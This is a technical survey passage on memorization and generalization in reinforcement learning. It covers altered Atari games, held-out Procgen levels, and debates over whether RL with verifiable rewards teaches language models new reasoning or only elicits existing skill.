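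The test shows whether a training set-up allows memorization, but not whether a finished agent, such as a record-breaking Atari player, memorized anything. Checking that requires changing the game the agent already plays.

### Atari games made easier

An agent's worse performance on a harder version of a game reveals little about how it played the original, because people do worse on harder games too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore mainly used changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory during play. It can stop all the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

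Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had already discovered the Pong shortcut in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using agents whose decisions people can inspect. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that influence an agent's choice, had not revealed it because they highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent seems to be watching the right things. HackAtari's "lazy enemy" version makes the opponent's paddle stand still whenever the ball is coming towards the agent. The ball is as visible as before, but the position of the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is.

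Blüml and colleagues tested six agents that play from screen images: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. They also tested several agents that receive a list or a simplified picture of the objects on the screen. All the agents had trained only on the original games. Sticky actions were on, so memorized sequences of moves can't explain the agents' scores on those games.

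HackAtari has more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. The agents played 17 of these games. The paper's main text gives the number of variations they faced as 30, but a figure caption gives 32 and the appendix lists 32. People played 15 of the 17 games, with one variation of each. The analysis kept 128 of the 160 participants, leaving out those who stopped playing or had technical trouble. The main text also mentions 134 players, which matches neither figure.

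Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The table shows how scores changed for two of the agents and for the human players.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
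| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing, player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues computed a relative change:

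change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M is the score on the original game, M′ is the score on the altered one, and R and R′ are the corresponding scores for random play. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 on both versions. PPO's change is therefore (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or −85%, and the human players' change is about +55%. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other picture-based agents generally lost more. The human players improved on 13 of the 15 games and got worse on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

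The comparison with people has several weaknesses. They always played the altered game last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks were frozen. An example of the instructions describes the change ("All cars are stopped"). With only eight or nine players per game, the averages are rough. Relative change also obscures how badly the people played. On the altered Pong, they lost by almost as much as PPO did. Still, none of this explains why an agent that had nearly mastered Pong lost heavily once the opponent stood still.

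### How IMPALA stayed above human level

IMPALA still scored above human level on average across all the variations, even though it lost more than half its score on most of the games that people also played.

Both are possible because IMPALA started so far ahead on some games. In Breakout it lost about 75% of its score, but the remaining 76 points were more than twice an expert's 30.5. The standard for "human level" was also low, because it came from experts playing the original games, and an expert would presumably score more on an easier version. IMPALA beat the experts' original scores on only five of the 15 variations that people played. Its high average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out extreme results, so a few enormous scores can't explain it. But the average also covers variations that people did not play, and IMPALA did very well on some of these. In Boxing with the boxers'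 positions switched, for example, it scored 94, against an expert's 12 on the original game.

IMPALA's scores are still evidence against the broadest reading of the study, that deep RL always ends in shortcuts. IMPALA trained on the same games for the same rewards, but it lost only 10% in Pong, where it was already a weaker player than PPO, and improved slightly in Freeway. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its training that might explain these results, but did not test them separately.

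### When a failure is only an unfamiliar picture

Blüml and colleagues conclude from the drops that the agents had never learned the intended skills. But an agent may have the skill and be unable to use it because it can't make sense of the altered screen, just as a good tennis player would play badly in glasses that turned everything upside down.

This objection looks right for changes of color. When the boxer turned red, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. Another agent, trained with the same algorithm but on plain silhouettes of the objects, scored 96 before and after the change. In Breakout, PPO's score didn't drop when all the bricks turned red, but it lost almost all of its score when the paddle and ball did, probably because it lost track of the ball.

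An older experiment tested the objection more directly. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an agent trained on Breakout scored 3 or less after small visual changes, such as added green lines. The researchers then trained a second network to repaint each altered frame in the style of the original game. Its pictures were poor, and often had bricks missing or in the wrong place, but with their help the same agent achieved high scores again. So the agent had kept its ability to play. (This doesn't show that the ability was the intended skill, since repainting the screen would rescue a shortcut just as well.)

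Whether this matters depends on the risk. An agent that fails when a ball changes color will cause accidents whatever the reason for the failure. But someone who wants to know what the agent could do at its best shouldn't find the failure reassuring if a simple filter would fix it.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper effect in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on 13 Atari games and then shifted the picture slightly into its own empty border, without cutting off any of the game. PPO's score fell by 88%. Agents that received each object's position relative to the player were almost unaffected, because the shift doesn't change those positions.

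In the same study, PPO lost only 7% on HackAtari variations, far less than in the 2025 paper. The two studies used different sets of games and variations, which is probably the main reason. The 7% is also an interquartile mean, so a total collapse on up to a quarter of the results might not show up in it. The size of a drop on HackAtari means little without a list of the changes.

### When easier for people is not easier for an agent

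In *HackAtari*, the paper that introduced the software, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO from scratch on some of the altered games. Even with this training, it scored 0 on Kangaroo without enemies, the same as the agent trained on the original game. The same happened on Donkey Kong without barrels, where people reached 50,000.

These games are easy for a person, who can see that the way to the top is clear. But an RL agent depends on finding rewards by chance early on, and removing the enemies from Kangaroo takes away the points it could have earned by punching them. A score of 0 on this version shows that the original agent had never learned to climb to the top when nothing was in the way. That doesn't mean a shortcut replaced a skill the agent would otherwise have learned, because the algorithm couldn't learn the climb even with direct practice.

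Pong is much better evidence. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO directly on the lazy-enemy version, it scored 18.1, so the algorithm can learn to play without relying on the opponent's movement. Their agents trained on the original game scored −12.6 on this version. The unfamiliar-picture objection is weak here too, since the ball and paddles look the same and only the opponent's movement is different. That change should have little effect on an agent that follows the ball, so the agents most likely learned the shortcut of following the opponent instead.

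So when an agent fails an altered game, the strength of the evidence that it never had the skill depends on the alteration. The evidence is fairly strong when the change removes one suspected cue, leaves everything else familiar, and produces a game that the same algorithm can learn. Few of the HackAtari variations have been checked for all three conditions.

### Follow-up work in 2026

For *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote many Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They trained PPO on 15 of the rewritten games, with three seeds each, and its score fell on most modifications, including simplifications and swapped character images. The drop therefore doesn't depend on quirks of the old emulator or on overwriting its memory. But both this team and the team that shifted the picture overlap with the one behind HackAtari, so neither study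 is an independent replication.

*JAXtari* also warns that a lower score is hard to interpret when a modification changes a game's aim, its difficulty or the best way to play it. The 2025 paper would have benefited from this warning. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to the picture, the rules and the rewards separately. The rewritten games also run much faster, and 100 million training steps take under an hour on one graphics chip. This makes it practical to train an agent on each altered game as well as test it there, which is the check that revealed the difference between Pong and Kangaroo.

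## Held-out levels and the generalization gap

Testing an agent on new levels from the same source as its training levels avoids most of the argument about fairness that can arise when an agent fails an altered game. The new levels are no harder on average and contain the same kinds of objects, so if the agent scores clearly lower on them, some of its training score must have depended on the particular levels it practised.

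### Levels made from a number

Drawing thousands of levels by hand would take too long, so researchers use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a number called the level seed. This is separate from the seed that fixes the random choices in a training run. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a running and jumping game with levels generated this way. Its generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number and size of the sections and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so a team can train an agent on 500 levels and test it on thousands of others with almost no chance of overlap.

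The generalization gap of a policy π is the difference between two averages:

gap(π) = R_train(π) − R_test(π)

Here R_train is the policy's average return on its training levels, and R_test is its average return on held-out levels from the same generator. The courier delivered in 90 of its 100 training levels but only 60 of 100 held-out levels, so its gap was 30 percentage points.

### How many levels CoinRun takes

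In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward, so the score is the percentage of levels in which the agent reaches the coin. Cobbe, Klimov and their team trained agents on eight sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000 levels. They trained another agent on a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the team repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also compared a small network, based on the DQN design, with a larger one from IMPALA.

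| Training levels | Small network, training → new | Gap | Larger network, training → new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 → 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 → 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 → 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 → 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 → 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 → 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 → 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 → 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 → 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 → 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 → 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 → 98.3 | −0.2 |

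Agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. After training on 100 levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. There were only five repeats, but results rarely varied by more than about two points between repeats, far less than the 33-point gap between training and new levels.

The small network's training scores fell from 99.5 to about 90 as the number of training levels grew, while its scores on new levels rose from 67 to 90, so someone who saw only the training scores would pick the wrong agent. An agent with a gap between its training scores and its scores on new levels may still have learned something general. The larger network, trained on 500 levels, had a gap of 19 points but reached the coin in 80% of levels it had never seen.

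Closing the generalization gap took far more levels in a second game, where the agent had to find its way through mazes between 3 and 25 squares wide while seeing only the 9-by-9 patch around it. Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and 6 points with 32,000, and the gap vanished only at 128,000. The agent needed memory to keep track of where it had been, and they suspected that its type of memory network was poorly suited to the job.

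### Sixteen games and a fixed order

Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, including CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap.

In many of these games, training scores began to rise once the set of levels was large enough, even though having more to learn normally lowers them. The same had happened in a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, where the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the many easy levels in a large set, from which an agent can learn skills that help with the hard ones. Skill learned on some levels was improving performance on others, which would not happen if the agent were only memorizing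 each level.

Training on 10,000 levels for 200 million steps takes a lot of compute, so the recommended test of generalization uses 500 levels. An easier setting, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, has also become very common. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to generalize. Agents trained under the standard protocol are therefore likely to overfit, which is useful for comparing methods. But this also means a large gap on Procgen shows how well a method generalizes from a few hundred levels, not the best it could do with more.

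They also imitated Atari games by giving agents the levels in a fixed order. Every episode started on the same level, success led to the next one, and any failure ended the episode. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the team then put the levels in random order, test scores showed that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general. The CoinRun results would roughly predict this, since an agent that never gets past level 20 has in effect trained on at most 20 levels.

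### Larger networks, regularization and added randomness

Training on more levels is the most reliable way to shrink the gap, but changes to the agent also help. On 500 CoinRun levels, moving to a larger network cut the gap from 27 points to 19, and an even larger one did better still. Larger networks also improved results across Procgen, where the smallest design almost completely failed to train. A larger network has more room to memorize, but it won't necessarily rely on memorization when the levels have a pattern it can learn instead.

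Regularization is a general name for techniques that discourage a network from fitting the details of its training data. Cobbe, Klimov and their team tried four, again with 500 levels:

- L2 regularization penalizes large weights in the network.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.
- Data augmentation, in their version, covers random patches of the picture with random colors.
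- Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network.

All four regularization methods raised scores on new levels, although dropout helped less than L2. Combining the three methods other than dropout gave only a slightly better result than the best of them alone, so they were probably addressing the same problem.

Randomness helped more than any of these. The team either sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one or gave the agent a bonus for varying its choices. The comparison with regularization isn't entirely even, because the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with L2 for 256 million. But the agents with more randomness also beat an ordinary agent in the same experiment.

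### Mazes that agents memorized despite the randomness

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) was much less encouraging about randomness. Its agents moved around small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones, for a maximum of 2.1 points per maze. In the simplest mazes, the best agents scored 2.1 in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. On new mazes, the agents trained on 10 scored −0.1, those trained on 100 scored 1.2, and those trained on 1,000 scored 2.0.

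The team then ran a version of the randomized-reward test. In each training maze, they reversed each object's reward with 50% probability, so nothing an agent learned about objects in one maze applied to another. Agents still scored the full 2.1 on 100 such mazes and 2.0 on 1,000. Starting agents in random places during training or using sticky actions improved scores on new mazes only a little, and neither change stopped agents from learning the random rewards almost perfectly.

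Adding randomness also failed to expose memorization. Agents trained on 10 mazes did badly on new ones, but they kept scoring well on their old mazes even with sticky actions and random starts, as an agent would if it had memorized a good move for every corridor.

The maze results probably differ from CoinRun's largely because a wrong move is more dangerous in CoinRun. One badly timed jump there can be fatal, so an agent that expects random moves has to keep a safe distance from obstacles, which helps on any level. In these mazes, a wrong step usually wastes only a little time, and a memorized route still works. The two teams also used different kinds of randomness, and neither tested this explanation. Cobbe, Klimov and their team expected the benefit of randomness to vary a lot between games. They also measured it on held-out levels, as Zhang and colleagues recommend even for games that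 are already random.

### Why a limited set of levels misleads an agent

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that the policy that does best on the training levels can be a very bad choice for new ones, even when both sets of levels come from the same generator.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the zoos where it trained, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favors the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

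They also ran an experiment in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. The episode ended when the agent answered correctly, and after each wrong answer it lost a point and had to guess again. An agent trained with DQN gave its best guess for a new picture and, if that was wrong, repeated it at every step.

Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 64% and a coat with probability 36%, and the episode stops after 20 guesses.

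- **Repeating the likelier answer** costs nothing if the item is a shirt and 20 points if it is a coat. The average cost is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points.
- **Guessing at random** is the best policy for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses. The best probabilities are proportional to √0.64 and √0.36, which gives 57% for "shirt" and 43% for "coat". The agent makes 0.75 wrong guesses on average if the item is a shirt and 1.33 if it is a coat, so the average cost is 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 1.33 = 0.96 points.
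- **Process of elimination** means trying "shirt" first and "coat" second. It costs one point 36% of the time, or 0.36 points on average.

The agent has learned the answers for the training pictures, so its first guess is right and it never needs a fallback. An agent that would repeat a wrong guess therefore gets the same training score as one that would rule it out, but on the new picture its penalty is 20 times as large.

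Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of a task in which an agent can't see everything that matters. The agent can see the whole picture of the shirt but doesn't know the correct rule for labelling it. The training levels are compatible with many possible environments, so each test episode is like being placed in one of them at random without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "about knowledge"). They prove that the policy with the best average score across these environments is also the best policy for new levels, if the agent's initial probabilities are right. Such a policy usually has to remember what has happened so far in the episode, as the process of elimination does. It may also take actions that aren't the best choice in any one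 of the environments, such as looking through windows.

This also helps explain the mixed results with randomness. An agent should act more randomly when it is less sure. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere ignores this, and Ghosh and colleagues show that it fails badly in some environments.

A limited set of levels also rewards an agent for recognizing which level it is in. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a speedrun, in which a player who has memorized a level takes a running jump because they know the landing spot is safe. They trained one CoinRun agent on 500 levels and another on an unlimited number. Out of a maximum score of 10, the first averaged 9.74 on its training levels and 7.47 on new ones, while the second averaged 9.14 and 9.05 respectively. The second agent also tended to take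 a few more steps to reach the coin, as a more cautious player would, though this varied a lot between levels.

The clearest example of level recognition comes from *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), in which Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues hid the walls and the goal in Procgen's maze game and trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes. The agent solved 85% of these, presumably by bumping into walls until it could tell which maze it was in. On new mazes it did about as well as random play.

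### Progress on Procgen up to 2026

Maze and Heist (a game about stealing a gem behind locked doors) were the hardest Procgen games for generalization. Ghosh and colleagues improved results on both by training four networks on overlapping sets of levels, with a penalty when their outputs differed. In a new level, the combined agent tends to act more randomly where the four networks differ, which roughly matches its randomness to its uncertainty.

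Zisselman and colleagues made a larger advance by noticing that exploration generalizes well. They trained an agent to visit as many different places as possible, ignoring the game's reward. After training on 200 mazes, its exploration score was 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, compared with a gap of 38.8% for an agent trained to reach the goal. Their method, ExpGen, uses one exploring network and ten networks trained on the game's reward. If enough of the ten select the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it explores for a while, which may bring it to a place where enough of them do.

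On Procgen, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, up from a previous best of 66%, and 74% of new Heist levels. Other methods were still better on games such as BigFish, and every method did poorly on Dodgeball. Zisselman and colleagues warn against exploring in unfamiliar places where a wrong action could be disastrous. So an agent that generalizes better on Procgen could be more prone to accidents elsewhere.

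Later work has found both gaps and improvements. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO still does significantly worse on new levels in every Procgen game. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), agents learned Maze and Heist by imitating experts instead of from rewards. They did better on new levels when the experts had less information, possibly because those experts had to explore. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports a significant improvement from networks that learn to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the game. The agents in these papers still train on 200 levels, so the large gaps of 2019 have shrunk in some games without more training levels.

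### Small gaps with poor scores

An agent that presses buttons at random will do equally badly on old and new levels, so its gap will be about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap alongside the test score and never in place of it. Trained agents can also have small gaps because they do poorly everywhere, as some of Zisselman and colleagues' results show. (PPG and IDAAC are two other RL algorithms.)

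| Game | Method | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaper | PPO | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Leaper | PPG | 9.3 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| BigFish | ExpGen with PPO | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| BigFish | IDAAC | 21.8 | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| Heist | PPO | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Heist | ExpGen with PPO | 9.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

In Leaper and BigFish, the agent with the smaller gap is much worse at the game. In Heist, the agent with the smaller gap is better, but we can tell this only from the scores.

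Even the test score is hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this for eight games. On new Heist levels, random play scored 3.15, and agents trained with PPO for 8 million steps scored 2.88, which is not distinguishable from random play. Training for 25 million steps raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the 3.54 that random play got there, but did not change their score on new levels.

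Keshari also found that the result can depend on how the tester picks actions from the policy's probabilities. In Miner, a digging game, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when the tester sampled each action from those probabilities. When the tester always took the likeliest action, the same agents scored 0.60, below the 1.17 scored by random play. Among the published Procgen codebases Keshari examined, eleven test on held-out levels, and nine of those left this choice to a default setting. The study is small, with three training seeds per network design and mostly short training. Still, measuring random play takes only minutes and would make any reported gap easier to interpret.

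### Levels from the same generator

A gap of zero together with a high test score is good evidence that an agent has learned a skill and not just particular levels, but only for the kinds of level that the generator makes. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) went outside that range by training agents on generated levels and then testing them on human-designed levels of the same game.

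In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents won 81% of new generated levels at medium difficulty and 57% at the highest. They won none of the five human-designed levels, although the hardest generated levels were of comparable difficulty. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting "on a higher level", to the generator instead of to individual levels. It didn't happen in Solarfox, where the player collects gems under fire. One agent got 63% of the maximum score on the hardest generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that training on generated levels can sometimes prepare an agent for human-designed ones.

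Held-out levels also can't show whether an agent depends on something the generator never changes. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so testing for goal misgeneralization requires moving it.

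## Whether language models gain skill or fit the test

Researchers can use a level generator to test a game-playing agent on levels they know it has never seen. They can rarely be sure that a language model hasn't seen the test questions, because holding questions out of RL doesn't remove them from the model's earlier training text. A higher score after RL could therefore come from recall, better use of skills the model already had, or new skill.

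### How RL with verifiable rewards works

A popular algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
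4. It adjusts the network so that the words in above-average answers become more likely and the words in below-average answers less likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage of answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. It can therefore learn only from questions it already solves some of the time.

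GRPO also has a clipping rule, which stops rewarding a change once a word's probability has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, from its earlier value. This prevents one lucky group of answers from changing the model too much.

The program checks only the final answer, so an answer recalled from a website earns the same reward as one the model worked out.

### Questions completed from fragments

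Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for recall by cutting questions short. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the model wrote the rest word for word. They compared two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama 3.1-8B from Meta. (The "7B" means about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.)

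| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that many RL papers use. When given only part of each question, the Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 but only 2.0% of LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. It could not have worked out so many answers from incomplete questions, so it must have seen many of the MATH-500 problems before.

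This makes gains on the older tests hard to interpret, though it doesn't show that the model can only recite. Wu and colleagues note that the model also performs well on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench when it sees the whole question. LIMR, whose ten-point gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, started from this same Qwen model. Contamination would produce that pattern, but chance could too, because each AIME test has only 30 questions.

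### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 with 50% probability instead of using a program to check it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were accurate. Rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Llama models and OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed level or got worse with random or wrong-answer rewards.

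Accurate rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed the Qwen model's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before RL, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, over 90% of its answers contained code.

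But this habit can explain only part of the gain. If every answer contained code and accuracy with and without code stayed the same, the score would be 60.9%, 11.5 points above the starting score. The other ten points must have come from higher accuracy on answers with code, without code, or both.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the clipping rule strengthens existing habits. With random rewards, the upward and downward changes mostly cancel out. But the rule adds a small upward push to a word's probability when it has fallen by more than 20%, and a downward push when it has risen by more than 20%. A word with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02, so it can get only the upward push, and words the model was already likely to write become even likelier.

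Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it mainly strengthens memorized answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes something similar. To test the idea, Wu's team generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. The Qwen model improved steadily with accurate rewards, but training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable improvement.

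They also traced some of the gain to the prompt format. The Qwen model did much worse on MATH-500 when its prompt used the standard chat format, which it had not been trained to handle. Much of the apparent progress was the model recovering the score it could already reach without that format.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both explanations. It argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and that random rewards harm strong models less because those models write fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce. It also says that its training questions don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but this is a weak reply to the contamination argument because that argument is about the test questions.

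*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. The study used newly generated maths problems and versions of a 7B OLMo model saved at different stages of its original training. Random rewards did little for versions from the main stage, but could produce large gains in versions saved soon after the developers switched to selected, task-focused text. One of these later versions rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs.

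The average gain in those 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the 80.0% is not typical of random rewards. Another of the paper's experiments is harder to dismiss as luck. It replaced the maths questions used in training with random strings of text and kept the rewards random. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%. Training contained no problems to solve and no information about which answers were correct, so it can only have made the model more likely to do something it could already do.

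*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, concludes that the cause is unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a random-reward run as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the control accounts for 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained, so only about 8 points depended on rewarding correct answers.

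### Whether RL only elicits what a model can already do

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Yue and colleagues asked whether all RLVR gains, including those from accurate rewards, might be of this kind. They compared models before and after RL on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c are correct, the estimate is:

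pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 10 attempts and 2 correct, pass@1 is 20%. For pass@3, 56 of the 120 possible choices of three attempts contain no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others from the same collection.

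| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the model's success rate with one attempt nearly tripled, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, programming and problems with pictures. On AIME 2024, one RL-trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while the model it was trained from solved those 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

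The table also shows clear overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and by only 3.2 on the new ones. The training score alone therefore greatly overstates how much the last 300 steps improved performance on new problems.

An obvious objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The starting model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model did so for four of six. This sample is very small, but the same pattern appeared on programming tests, where a guess has almost no chance of passing.

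### Later evidence that RL can extend a model's range

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, a project that trained a model for longer. The range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others.

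*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before training, but lost the ability to solve others. The overall score hid the gains because it also counted the losses, so it can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems.

Some of those new successes may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Retesting the starting model on the same problems would show how many are. A second result in the paper avoids this issue. When training used only the hardest group of problems, the trained model's pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests.

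*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the problems that models stop solving after RL training to questions the starting model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct answer. This is a fault in the training method and doesn't imply a fixed limit on RL.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But its method combines RL with guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a weaker one solves. The gains are therefore better evidence about the combination than about RL alone.

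Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems provide cleaner evidence because the Qwen model could not have memorized them. After training with accurate rewards, Qwen outscored the best of 16 attempts by its starting version, but Llama did not. Most of these results fit the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that RL makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behavior near the edge of its ability.

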